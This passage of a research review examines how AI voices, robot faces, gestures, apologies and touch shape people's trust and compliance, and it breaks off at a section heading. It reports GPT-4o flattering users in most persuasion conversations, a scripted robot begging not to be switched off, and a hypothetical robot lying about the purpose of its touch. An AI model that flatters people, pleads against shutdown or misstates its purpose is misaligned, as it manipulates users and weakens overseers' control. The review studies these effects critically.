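People can hear a smile, because smiling changes the shape of the mouth and so the sound of speech. In *If your device could smile* (2020), Torre and colleagues used an investment game to test how a smiling voice affects trust. In the usual version, a player decides how much money to give a partner, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to give back. The amount the player hands over shows how much they trust the partner, so researchers can measure trust without relying on a questionnaire.

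In this experiment, people played a game with a virtual agent that spoke with or without a smile in its voice. The agent treated some players fairly and others unfairly. Players trusted it more when it spoke with a smile, and this difference lasted as the game went on, even when the agent kept treating them unfairly.

This is the clearest sign of harm in the experiments that varied the voice. After several rounds, a player who keeps losing money has good evidence of what the agent is like, and its cheerful tone should no longer matter. Players could still have taken the agent's behavior into account, becoming warier of both voices but giving the smiling agent more than its behavior justified.

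A smile may have affected investments because the game depends on the partner's goodwill, and people normally take friendliness as a sign of goodwill. Friendliness is much weaker evidence that someone can recognise appendicitis, which may be why a warm voice didn't affect diagnoses. If this is right, a warm voice will have more influence when an assistant asks for money, personal information or company than when it answers a factual question. That would be a problem for consumers, because those are the requests a company is most likely to profit from.

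### Emotional sounds without words

Some robots communicate with wordless musical phrases that imitate the rise and fall of emotional speech. Researchers at Georgia Tech call this emotional musical prosody. It is useful for studying honesty because the robot can't influence people through what it says.

Savery, Zahray and Weinberg (2020), in *Emotional Musical Prosody for the Enhancement of Trust in Robotic Arm Communication*, had 46 people work with a virtual robot arm to predict the next number in a sequence, 80 times. The arm first pointed to its own guess, which was right 70% of the time. After each answer, it reacted with a gesture of joy, shame, sadness or anger. One group also heard a sung phrase that matched the emotion, another heard a single note, and a third heard nothing.

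On a questionnaire afterwards, the average trust score was 0.71 with the sung phrases, 0.57 with the notes and 0.62 with silence. If the sounds had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. But the three groups followed the arm's suggestions about equally often, including just after it had misled them. Across all participants, the correlation between trust scores and agreement with the arm was 0.12, so the scores barely predicted whether a person would take its advice.

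With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on behaviour. Still, a company that measured only trust would have concluded that the singing worked. The notes, which didn't fit the emotion, gave the arm its lowest average score, and two people in that group called the sounds "horrible" and "annoying".

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Establishing Human-Robot Trust through Music-Driven Robotic Emotion Prosody and Gesture*, Savery, Rose and Weinberg (2020) split 24 students into two groups. One group heard the wordless musical voice of Shimi, a robot that moves to music, and the other heard a commercial synthetic voice read out emotional tweets. The average trust score was 8% higher for the musical voice, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

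One group heard tweets and the other heard no words, so the students may have been reacting to the tweets. They trusted the musical voice more, but they recognised emotions better from the speaking voice. Students who heard the musical voice also rated Shimi as much more conscious. That was one answer among 40, so it is weak evidence, but critics of emotional robots worry about this kind of belief. Most of the other experiments didn't measure whether people thought the machine felt anything.

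### Adding speech to text

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding speech makes a language model seem more reliable, rather than whether one voice works better than another. In the study, 2,165 American adults each asked an imitation chatbot 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers, and some also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Nobody had to rely on memory, so the study avoids a common problem in comparing speech with text.

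People who heard the voice rated the chatbot as slightly more humanlike, by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. They also rated its answers as more accurate, and this effect was stronger for answers about health than for those about medication or careers. Reading an answer aloud doesn't make it more accurate, so to that extent the voice misled them.

The voice made no general difference on the other measures. Listeners didn't rate the chatbot as more trustworthy overall or think its mistakes would be less risky, and they were just as likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere. The chatbot introduced some answers with "I found" and others with "the system found". Using "I" didn't make it seem more humanlike, but it did make medication advice seem more accurate and less risky.

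*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,530 adults from four generations, aged 18 to 78. Adding speech made a chatbot seem more humanlike and more accurate to all four generations, according to a summary from Google Research.

KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a University of Kansas survey of 277 people who use voice assistants. Those who found their assistant more humanlike tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more tended to see less security risk and have less intention of giving it up. The humanlike qualities were linked to lower perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, not directly.

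A survey can't establish the headline's claim, because people who don't worry about security may enjoy their assistants more for that reason. An experiment could settle this by giving people the same assistant with different voices and asking for their bank details. If the headline is right, the effect is worrying, because people can't tell from a pleasant voice what a company does with its recordings.

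### Selling and arguing aloud

Marketing researchers have found conflicting results. In an experiment with 212 people, Voorveld and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, had an assistant recommend a camera. One version used prosody that fitted what the customer already knew. Human salespeople do this by stressing new information, such as the camera's name when a customer asks which camera is lightest. People who heard this version liked the brand more than people who read the recommendation. The researchers attribute the difference to the voice seeming more human and more personal.

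*Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) reports the opposite from an experiment in which 450 people used a text assistant or one of two voice assistants. To the researchers' surprise, people found the text assistant more humanlike, which was associated with a better opinion of the brand and a stronger intention to buy. Listening also took more mental effort, which could make people more aware that someone was trying to sell them something.

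Voorveld and colleagues suggest that synthetic speech has to reach a certain quality before people hear it as humanlike. That would explain why a clumsy voice did worse than text and a better voice outperformed it, and it would also mean that newer voices should sell more than either one. However, the camera result compares a voice with text, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the prosody and how much from having a voice at all.

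Language models can also change people's opinions in conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 616 people in Britain rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own opinions. When the researchers told the model to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, people moved 0.96 points in that direction compared with the control group. When they told it to hold the opposite view, people moved 0.38 points the other way. When they assigned it no position, people moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

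The experiment had no text group and didn't vary the voice, so it can't show whether speech added anything. The transcripts do offer a hint about manner and content. The researchers used another AI model to check them for sycophancy, meaning that GPT-4o flattered people or avoided really challenging them, and found it in at least 86% of the conversations in every group that talked to GPT-4o. Sycophancy wasn't associated with how far people's opinions moved, but people enjoyed sycophantic conversations more and thought them more persuasive. GPT-4o cited evidence most often when arguing that feminism had not gone far enough, which was also when it changed opinions most.

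A sympathetic tone might work like flattery, making a conversation feel convincing without changing people's conclusions. That would fit the results on diagnoses and the robot arm. But this is only a possibility, because transcripts don't record tone and the researchers didn't assign the flattery at random.

Other recent experiments on persuasion leave the question open. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a language model changed people's opinions in both text and audio, but the audio group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript during the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the stronger result in its title, but cautions that spoken conversation differs from text in many ways.

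### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial, long enough to study the effects of talking to the same voice every day, which a single session can't show. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for at least five minutes a day. They also gave some people personal topics to discuss and others impersonal ones, and let the rest choose.

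The trial measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, such as distress when separated from the chatbot. None of these is trust or compliance, but a person who feels they need an assistant is likely to keep relying on it. The table gives the main results for people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
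| Average use per day | 4.35 minutes | 5.56 minutes | 6.16 minutes |
| Loneliness, compared with text | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence, compared with text | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use, compared with text | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All the differences from text in the table are statistically significant but very small, given that emotional dependence, for example, was measured on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used either voice ended up slightly less dependent than people who typed, even though OpenAI had warned in its GPT-4o system card that humanlike audio could increase emotional reliance.

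The advantage faded with heavy use. As daily use increased, people with the neutral voice socialized less and showed more signs of problematic use than people who used text for as long. People with the engaging voice did not clearly differ from text users in these ways. If emotional tone made voice assistants harmful, people with the engaging voice should have fared worse than those with the neutral one.

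This result doesn't show that expressive voices are harmless, for two reasons. First, the instructions for the engaging voice changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded. Its words may have helped people while its tone had no effect, or its words may have offset harm from its tone.

Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot can also hide harm from an engaging voice. People spent longest with that voice, and heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. If a warm voice keeps a man talking for an extra ten minutes every evening and he stops ringing his brother, an analysis that compares him only with people who type for just as long will miss that harm. But the researchers didn't control how long people talked, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Most people spent only about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, so we can infer little from the results about someone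 who talks to it for hours.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers on 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from outside the trial, all from late 2024. They were looking for signs such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. Most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

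This doesn't show that the voice made people emotional, because someone who wants to talk about a break-up may choose voice, while someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will probably type. Comparing ChatGPT's two voice modes is more informative. The older mode, which turned written replies into speech, triggered the classifiers slightly more often than the newer one, which could hear and produce tone directly. If expressive tone were the main cause, the newer mode should have triggered them more often. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have got used to the newer mode.

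The emotional conversations were also concentrated among a small number of people. About 6,000 heavy users of the newer voice mode, whom the researchers tracked, showed more emotional signs than randomly chosen users. In a survey, these heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel upset if its voice or personality changed, though most did not think of it as a friend. An average can therefore hide a strong effect on a few people, since a trial of a thousand might include only a handful who would become attached to a voice.

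### Which findings depend on older voices

Speech technology has changed a great deal since many of these experiments were done. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) reports that synthetic speech is now so good that the usual quality tests no longer distinguish between systems.

Results in which a synthetic voice did badly are the most likely to be out of date. These include the 2022 finding that text seemed more human than speech, and the Shimi experiment, whose "state-of-the-art" speaking voice dates from 2020 or before. A current voice reading the same tweets might well do better than the humming.

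Kirkland and colleagues' findings on confidence should hold for longer, since the cues they tested also work in human speech, and a better synthesiser ought to reproduce them more faithfully. The effect of a smiling voice will probably last too, because listeners also respond to smiles in human voices, though it may not be the same size today.

The ChatGPT studies used voices that could respond to a user's tone, but OpenAI has since replaced those voices with GPT-Live. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues used recent software, but only to play recordings, so neither voice could react to a worried listener. Frantzi and colleagues let people interrupt GPT-4o, but separate software read out its written replies.

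None of these experiments varied only the emotional tone of one of the newest live models while keeping its words the same. This is difficult because a live model generates its words as it speaks. But large experiments with live voices are feasible. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes one in which 4,300 people spoke by phone with lifelike AI agents. The experiment was designed to separate the influence of a male or female voice from that of the arguments. A similar experiment could compare a sympathetic voice with a flat one. If the agents gave both good and bad advice, it would also show whether sympathy makes people follow the bad advice.

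## How do a robot's face, gestures and movements change trust and compliance?

A robot can communicate with its face and body as well as its voice. It might crouch while giving a warning, or look sad while apologising for dropping something. Researchers have tested whether such displays lead people to follow a robot's requests, forgive its mistakes or feel sorry for it.

Most of these experiments used a real robot but few participants, and the robot's words often changed along with its face or gestures. As in the experiments on voices, the most useful ones kept the words the same.

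### Requests and advice

In *Designing persuasive robots*, Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012) had a robot make suggestions to 32 people using vocal cues, bodily cues, both, or neither. People followed the suggestions more often when the robot used nonverbal cues, and bodily cues persuaded them more than vocal ones did. A law that restricted only a robot's tone of voice might therefore miss the more persuasive cues. But the experiment was small, and a gesture can make a speaker more engaging without expressing any emotion.

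*Improving Request Compliance through Robot Affect* (Moshkina, 2012) used clearly emotional displays and kept the words identical. Each participant played an inspector at a mock explosion site, guided by a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall. The experimenter said the robot could sense things that people couldn't. Partway through the tour, the lights went out. The robot then said something was wrong and they needed to evacuate immediately. Finally, it asked the inspector to proceed to the exit.

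One group saw a calm robot. A second group saw the robot hang its head, clench and unclench its hands and look quickly from side to side, while it spoke faster and at a higher pitch. For a third group, it did all this and also crouched with one hand in front of its face.

After the direct request to leave, people with the calm robot took an average of 6.7 seconds to reach a mark on the floor, compared with 5.4 seconds for those with the nervous robot and 4.0 seconds for those with the one that also cowered. None of the 14 people with the calm robot moved when it first mentioned evacuating, compared with 8 of the 27 people in the other two groups. The differences in speed among the three groups were not statistically significant, but people with the calm robot were significantly slower than the other two groups combined.

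The voice changed along with the posture, so the crouch may explain only part of the effect. People who saw the crouch also felt more nervous afterwards than people who saw the calm robot. They may have caught the robot's apparent fear or taken it as evidence of danger.

In Scarantino's terms, a frightened crouch represents a threat and directs other people to get away from it. The crouch fit this experiment's story, in which the site was supposed to be dangerous. But participants couldn't check for the danger, so they might have left just as quickly if the robot had cowered at nothing. Moshkina didn't include a false alarm, so the experiment shows faster compliance but doesn't test whether people relied on the robot appropriately.

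*A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Wills and others in which people complied more with a robot's request for donations when its gaze and facial expressions responded appropriately to what was going on around it. The responsive face may have made the robot seem attentive, but a robot's attentiveness is not evidence that a charity deserves the money.

A robot's apparent status also affects compliance. According to Faber and colleagues, Saunderson and Nejat found in 2021 that people were more willing to follow requests from a robot presented as a peer than from one presented as an authority figure. If this holds more widely, a companion robot that looks friendly and slightly helpless may get more compliance than one that looks commanding. A company that wants people to do what its robot asks would then benefit from having it show weakness, such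 as by slumping.

### Displays that didn't persuade

In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025) found that an emotional robot changed what people believed about it but hardly changed their views on the subject it discussed. A Nao robot interviewed university students about their study habits and recommended seven to nine hours of sleep a night and two to four cups of coffee a day.

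In the emotional version, software estimated the emotion in each answer from its wording and chose a reply to match. The robot's eyes also turned yellow for joy and blue for sadness. In the neutral version, the robot followed a fixed script with its eye lights off.

The students rated their agreement with six statements about sleep and caffeine before and after the interview. Overall, the emotional robot didn't bring them any closer to its views. Their agreement that moderate caffeine can help with studying rose from 2.9 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The researchers called this change significant, but they reported a p-value of 0.158, which means that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

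The researchers then offered everyone a drink. About 54% of the students who had talked to the emotional robot chose one with caffeine, compared with 27% of the others. That difference could also be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the emotional robot discouraged people from choosing caffeine.

The students still rated the emotional robot as more capable of emotions, such as feeling happy or scared. They also rated it higher for emotional responsiveness, with an average of 29.1 compared with 22.3 for the neutral robot. An emotional display can therefore encourage a belief about a robot's feelings without changing people's other beliefs or their behavior. The EU's ban on manipulative techniques would probably not apply in such cases.

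The emotional robot also used different words and even said that it had felt frustrated, so its eyes may have contributed little to these results. Buracchio and colleagues analysed only 34 of the 42 interviews. They dropped five because of technical faults and three because the robot had matched the student's emotions too rarely, so the emotional group contains only conversations that went fairly well.

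Some of the reported statistics are also inconsistent. For example, the researchers reported that students attributed significantly more intentions to the emotional robot (p = 0.048), but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25. The evidence for differences in attributed emotion and perceived responsiveness is stronger.

Emotional gestures can reduce trust. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments with opposite results. In the first, by Takahashi and others, a humanoid robot used full-body movements to establish cooperative relationships with people in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In the second, by Becker and others, people playing a different cooperation game trusted a robot with emotional gestures less than a neutral one and cooperated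 with it less.

The setting may explain some of the conflict. Zibetti and colleagues point out that a smile can mean opposite things in cooperation and competition. A robot that smiles after taking someone's money may seem to be gloating. That doesn't fit well with Torre and colleagues' finding that people kept trusting a smiling voice more even when the agent treated them unfairly, so neither result can be assumed to hold in every game.

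### Apologies after a mistake

Robot makers want people to keep using robots that drop things and misunderstand instructions. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) asked people to make an omelette with BERT2, a humanoid robot with a digital face. Each person worked with three versions of the robot, which handed them polystyrene eggs. The table shows the results for the 21 people in the analysis.

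| Version | What it did | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | People who would give it the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stayed silent and dropped nothing | 2.57 | 6 |
| B | Stayed silent, dropped an egg and tried again | 2.00 | 0 |
| C | Talked, dropped an egg, looked sad, apologised and tried again | 2.66 | 15 |

Most people preferred the talking robot even though the task took about 50% longer with it. They trusted it about as much as the silent robot that dropped nothing, and significantly more than the silent robot that dropped an egg.

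Some of this extra trust was reasonable. The talking robot asked whether people were ready before handing them anything, and warned them when it was about to try a different method. One participant said the silent robots made them nervous about when to hold out a hand. But the talking robot and version B both dropped an egg, so the extra trust couldn't be based on a better record of handling eggs.

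It is also impossible to tell how much the sad face contributed, because version C differed from version B in many ways. At least six people reacted visibly to the apology and the face, and three seemed to mirror the robot's expression. Many also put up with problems. Speech recognition failed in at least nine sessions, and one man had to say "yes" four times before the robot let go of an egg, but he still chose the talking robot.

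At the end, the talking robot asked people whether it had got the job. One woman answered "maybe" and then "yes", but chose version A on the questionnaire. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" in his notes. The researchers concluded that people will lie to robots, though they couldn't tell whether people did so to spare the robot's feelings or their own. They point out that this could be serious if a robot checks whether an elderly person has taken their medicine, because someone who doesn't want to disappoint the robot may say they have when they haven't.

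One man said he felt worse about refusing the robot the job because its face looked sad, but the researchers had not programmed any reaction to his answer. The robot had looked sad earlier, when it dropped the egg, and he apparently still saw sadness when its face was neutral. If one false display changes how people interpret the robot's later behaviour, an evaluator who checks each expression separately will underestimate that display's effect.

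*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) measured trust repeatedly as a robot succeeded, failed and apologised. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a screen for a face. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a storage area. The robot looked glad after a success, and after a failure it looked sad, apologised and asked for a second chance.

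In the brick-fetching task, average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology. The researchers calculated how much of the lost trust came back:

trust recovered = (65.6 − 57.0) ÷ (76.5 − 57.0) = 44%

In the counting task, the figure was 38%. These percentages describe what happened after the display, and the display may have caused only part of it. Every participant saw the sad face and heard the apology, so we can't tell how much trust would have returned if the robot had stood still for a minute or apologised with a blank face.

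After the apology in the brick-fetching task, people found the robot at least as friendly and communicative as before, but its competence ratings recovered only partly. This makes sense, because an apology is better evidence of politeness than of competence. After one failed task, 90% of the students would have given the robot another chance, but after two only 63% would, even though it had apologised both times.

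The five students with the most negative attitudes towards robots trusted the robot even less after its first apology. Some of the sceptical students said that on a noisy building site, with work to finish, they would prefer immediate action to an apology. Five people are too few to support a general rule, but their objection is reasonable. If a company can make its robot more reliable, it should do that instead of making the robot look sorry.

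Jost, Le Pévédic and Duhaut (2012) came closer to isolating the effect of gesture in *Study of the Importance of Adequacy to Robot Verbal and Non Verbal Communication*. They asked 60 people at a robotics competition to imagine that a small humanoid robot had recommended a film they disliked. The robot said it was really sorry, and repeated the same words with three different gestures.

When the robot apologised with an apologetic gesture, 97% of people judged it "rather" or "totally" sincere, and 83% found it "rather" or "totally" credible. When it apologised with a gesture of intense joy, 30% found it "not at all" credible and 32% found it "totally" credible. The experiment didn't measure whether people would follow the robot's film advice again.

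People judged the robot's sincerity by whether its gesture suited its words, although it had no more regret in one version than in another. A company can therefore make a robot's apology seem sincere by choosing the right animation. This way of judging sincerity resembles Coeckelbergh's standard of suiting the social context, and the experiment shows how easily a robot can meet that standard without feeling any regret.

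People don't seem to mind if a robot's gestures occasionally don't match its speech. In a second experiment, 26 students watched a robot hold four conversations in which some of its gestures didn't fit what it was saying. They gave the highest credibility rating 60% of the time, and none found the robot unpleasant.

### Sympathy for the robot

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants ...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a robot asks people not to switch it off. The 85 participants, nearly all students, thought they were helping to improve a Nao robot's software. They worked with the robot to plan a week and answered its questions for about ten minutes. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked.

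For 43 of the participants, the robot immediately objected, saying "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent.

The researchers also varied the robot's manner during the conversation. It joked with half of the participants, told them about its birthday and said it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the rest, it kept to the task and made remarks such as "You prefer pizza. This worked well." The robot's manner had no detectable effect on whether people left it on.

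The experiment shows that a robot's plea can change what people do, but not how much the plea's tone or gestures contribute. It didn't compare the robot's words with its emotional displays, because the researchers created the two manners mainly by changing what the robot said. They also didn't test the same plea in a flat voice, or a silent plea in which the robot shrank back from the participant's hand. The robot said in words that it was scared, so a standard written for text would cover that claim.

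People left the robot on for different reasons. Some said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice. The number who left it on may therefore overstate how many took its fear seriously.

Hesitation is even harder to interpret. People who switched off the businesslike robot took an average of 14.4 seconds to do so after it objected, compared with 6.2 seconds for the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the businesslike robot's plea clashed with people's impression of it, because it had shown no emotion until then. If so, the longer pause may show surprise more than concern.

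People liked the chatty robot more, and those who liked the robot more felt more stressed after deciding whether to switch it off. A friendly robot could therefore make an ordinary decision unpleasant without changing what people decide.

Zibetti and colleagues tested a robot's wordless facial expressions and gestures on 22 children aged 6 to 11. Each child made a necklace with QTrobot, a small humanoid with a screen for a face. The child showed the robot a bead, and the robot responded by displaying happiness or sadness with its face, its body or both. The child could then keep the bead or choose another.

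The children kept the bead after 117 of the robot's 132 happy reactions and replaced it after 124 of its 132 sad ones. Using the face and body together had no more effect than using either alone, perhaps because the children followed the robot's cues so often that there was little room for improvement.

Taking a partner's advice is reasonable when making a necklace together, and a child loses almost nothing by swapping a bead. These results therefore don't show that children would give up something important to please a robot. The experiment also had no condition in which the robot didn't react, so we don't know how often the children would have changed their minds anyway.

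However, the researchers set the order of the robot's happy and sad reactions partly at random, so the reactions were unrelated to the beads. The children changed their necklaces to suit preferences the robot didn't have. Each child saw only 12 reactions, which gave them little chance to discover this.

### Movements that show what a robot will do next

Robots without faces can use movement to show what they are about to do. In *ExpressMM*, Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a one-armed, wheeled robot that helps with assembly work. An AI model that interprets images and text chooses actions, such as approaching, waiting or handing over a tool, and decides how the robot gestures. A second model turns each action into motor commands. The robot can change its plan if a person interrupts.

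A classroom audience watched a researcher work with the robot and then filled in a questionnaire. They reported that they could interpret its actions and intentions, and they found it predictable and safe. But they weren't relying on the robot themselves, and someone who has to put a hand near its arm might want more evidence.

A movement that signals "please take it" is easier to check than a sad face. When a robot holds out a screwdriver, the person finds out whether the signal was accurate as soon as they try to take it, because the robot either lets go or keeps its grip.

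Robots can also use movement to engage people and convey emotion. Pashangpour and colleagues describe a study of a lamp-like robot in which people found expressive movements more engaging than functional ones, especially in social tasks. In another study, Shimi, the robot that moves to music, conveyed emotions more accurately through moving gestures than through still poses. Most of the experiments they review measured whether people understood a movement or what they thought of the robot, not whether graceful movement made people trust a robot too much.

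### What weakens the evidence

The most common weakness is that the robot's words and displays changed together. To measure what BERT2's sad face added, Hamacher and colleagues would have needed to compare version C with a fourth version that apologised in the same words but with a neutral face. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the apology and the warnings alone produced the results.

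Small samples are another serious problem. In an experiment that compares two groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect, measured in standard deviations. This gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A medium-sized effect, with a d of 0.5, requires about 64 people in each group. Moshkina had about 14 in each group, and Buracchio and colleagues had 19 in one and 15 in the other.

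Buracchio and colleagues could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect on persuasion. Small samples also cast doubt on positive results, because only a large difference is likely to reach significance in a small experiment. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the published effects will tend to be too large.

Researchers need fewer participants if each person sees every version of the robot, as in the BERT2 experiment. But participants can then see what changes between versions and may guess what the researchers hope to find. For example, someone who meets a silent robot that drops an egg and then a sad-looking one that apologises could easily work out the purpose of the experiment.

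In some experiments, a hidden human operator makes the robot seem more capable than it is. An operator chose the responses of the Nao robot that objected to being switched off, and another controlled QTrobot to suit each child's pace. This lets researchers test an emotional display before a robot can use it well on its own. A robot working alone will sometimes show the wrong emotion, such as delight at bad news. Buracchio and colleagues cite a study by Cramer and others in which emotional responses that seemed inappropriate harmed the interaction. Experiments with hidden operators may therefore overstate the benefits of emotional displays in real products.

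A robot's novelty could exaggerate or hide an effect. Moshkina's participants spent only two or three minutes with the robot, and 10 of the 21 people who worked with BERT2 had never had contact with a robot at home or work. People might respond less to a robot's sad face after it has dropped many eggs. But someone who has lived with a robot for a year may have grown attached to it, and its distress could then affect them much more than it affects a student in a laboratory. Naderi and colleagues found slightly less recovery after the second apology than after the first, but the second task was different, so repetition may not have been the cause.

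Videos and imagined situations create further uncertainty. Pashangpour and colleagues review several studies of expressive movement that showed people clips online, and Jost and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had disliked a film. These methods are a reasonable way to find out what a gesture seems to mean, but a poor way to find out whether someone will obey a robot, because a viewer has nothing to gain or lose and the robot isn't in the room.

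### How far the effects generalise

In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, the robot's objection made people with relatively favourable attitudes towards robots hesitate longer before switching it off, but had no clear effect on people with very negative attitudes. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, emotional displays will have the most influence on people who already like robots, and these people are also the most likely to buy one.

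The task also matters. Two of the people who chose the talking BERT2 said they might choose a silent one for work. In Naderi and colleagues' experiment, people wanted different things after different failures. A robot that brings the wrong brick can go back for the right one, but a robot that miscounts the bricks needs to provide evidence, such as a photograph, so that someone can check its answer. A sad face doesn't correct the mistake or provide that evidence.

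Designers also can't assume that robots affect people as other people do. Faber and colleagues had a robotic table roll up to 44 students who thought their experiment was over. It carried a tablet with a request to answer up to 300 more questions. Tall people tend to be more persuasive than short ones, but the students answered an average of 133 questions when the table was 95 cm high and 81 when it was 132 cm high. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the taller table made students less comfortable.

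The table had no face and displayed no emotion, but its height still seems to have influenced how much people did for it. The students didn't mention it when they explained their decisions. They said they wanted to help, were curious or had to get back to studying. Asking people whether a robot's body influenced them is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

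## What do touch, warmth and simulated heartbeats lead people to believe and do?

People can look away from a robot's sad face or turn down its voice, but they have to move away to escape its touch. Touch also acts directly on the body, so a slow, steady rhythm against the skin may calm someone who knows that a motor is producing it. Telling them that the robot feels nothing won't necessarily undo the effect.

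*The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021) describes a model from social psychology in which affectionate touch can make people feel secure because they interpret it as a sign of care, or can change the body without any interpretation. The model was meant for people who are close to each other, so it may not fit robots. But the distinction matters for honesty, because a touch that works only on the body doesn't need to cause any belief, true or false.

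### A robot that breathes

The Haptic Creature is a furry, cat-sized robot that lies on a person's lap and expresses emotion by purring, stiffening its ears and changing how it breathes. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touch-Centered Calming Interaction with a Social Robot*, Sefidgar, MacLean and colleagues had 38 women stroke it for just over a minute at a time, once while it breathed 20 times a minute and once while it was switched off. A board hid the robot and ear covers blocked its sound, so the women had to rely on touch.

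When the robot breathed, the women's heart rates were about 1.2 beats per minute lower than when it was off, and their breathing slowed slightly. They also said they felt happier and less anxious. Their skin conductance, which rises when people are aroused and sweat more, did not change significantly. The effect was small, and it was measured in young women who mostly liked animals.

Sefidgar and colleagues chose that way of breathing to express relaxation. The women may have responded to what felt like a relaxed animal, or any slow movement under the hand might have had the same effect. The comparison with a motionless robot couldn't distinguish between these explanations, but a comparison with a cushion that rose and fell at the same rate might have.

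*Inducing Calmness With Pocket-Sized Robotics* (2026) reports a larger drop in children, whose heart rates averaged 3.37 beats a minute lower when they interacted with a hand-held robot by touch than when they only held it. The effect varied widely from child to child, with a standard deviation of 7.32 beats. The robot may have worked partly by giving the children something to concentrate on, which wouldn't require them to think it was alive.

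A robot's hand on the shoulder has had less consistent effects. Willemse, Toet and van Erp (2017), in *Affective and Behavioral Responses to Robot-Initiated Social Touch*, had 39 people watch frightening short films with a Nao robot sitting on the arm of the couch. Eight times, the robot said something soothing, such as "Luckily, it's just a movie". For about half the people, it also laid a hand on their shoulder. The touch had no detectable effect on their heart rate, breathing, skin conductance or cortisol, a stress hormone, and it did not change what they thought of the robot.

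In a similar experiment with 67 people, Willemse and van Erp (2018, *Social Touch in Human–Robot Interaction*) found that the robot's touch did reduce physical signs of stress and made people feel closer to it. The effect was the same whether or not participants had chatted and played games with the robot beforehand. With only about 20 people in each group, the earlier experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller one.

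### The same stroke with two purposes

In 2011, Chen, Kemp and others at Georgia Tech reported an experiment that shows how much people's interpretation of a robot's touch matters. Each of 56 people lay on a hospital bed while a robotic nurse moved a towel-covered hand along their forearm and back again. The robot made the same movement for everyone, but it told half of them that the purpose was to clean their arm and told the others, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well."

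Ten of the 28 people who thought the robot was comforting them said they would have preferred it not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 who thought it was cleaning them. The group who thought it was cleaning them also considered the touch more necessary. Everyone in both groups let the robot touch them a second time.

Skin conductance rose during the contact whatever the robot had said, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much it rose. They had usable recordings from only 40 people, so they could have missed a real difference. Still, the results suggest that people are roused by a robot's touch whatever its purpose, but that the purpose affects whether they welcome it.

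The same stroke can be part of a wash or a gesture of sympathy, so the meaning of a touch, like that of Cozmo's lowered head, depends on more than the movement. A company could use this ambiguity to mislead people. Patients may prefer a touch meant to clean them to one meant to comfort them, so a robot could say it was cleaning a woman's arm when its designers had programmed the stroke to keep her quiet. The designers' instructions would show that the robot's statement was false.

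The experiment made the purpose unusually clear, and the researchers excluded six people who misunderstood it. People who aren't given an explanation come up with their own. When a Nao robot patted students' hands in Hoffmann and Krämer's experiment, some thought it was trying to bond with them or calm them, and others thought it was emphasising its words. One woman was terrified at first because she thought the robot had broken.

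Explaining a touch in advance doesn't always help. People responded less favourably when the robotic nurse spoke before touching them than when it spoke afterwards, perhaps because its voice startled them. Hoffmann and Krämer cite a later experiment with a different robot, Pepper, in which people felt safer and more comfortable when it announced the touch.

### Effort, requests and donations

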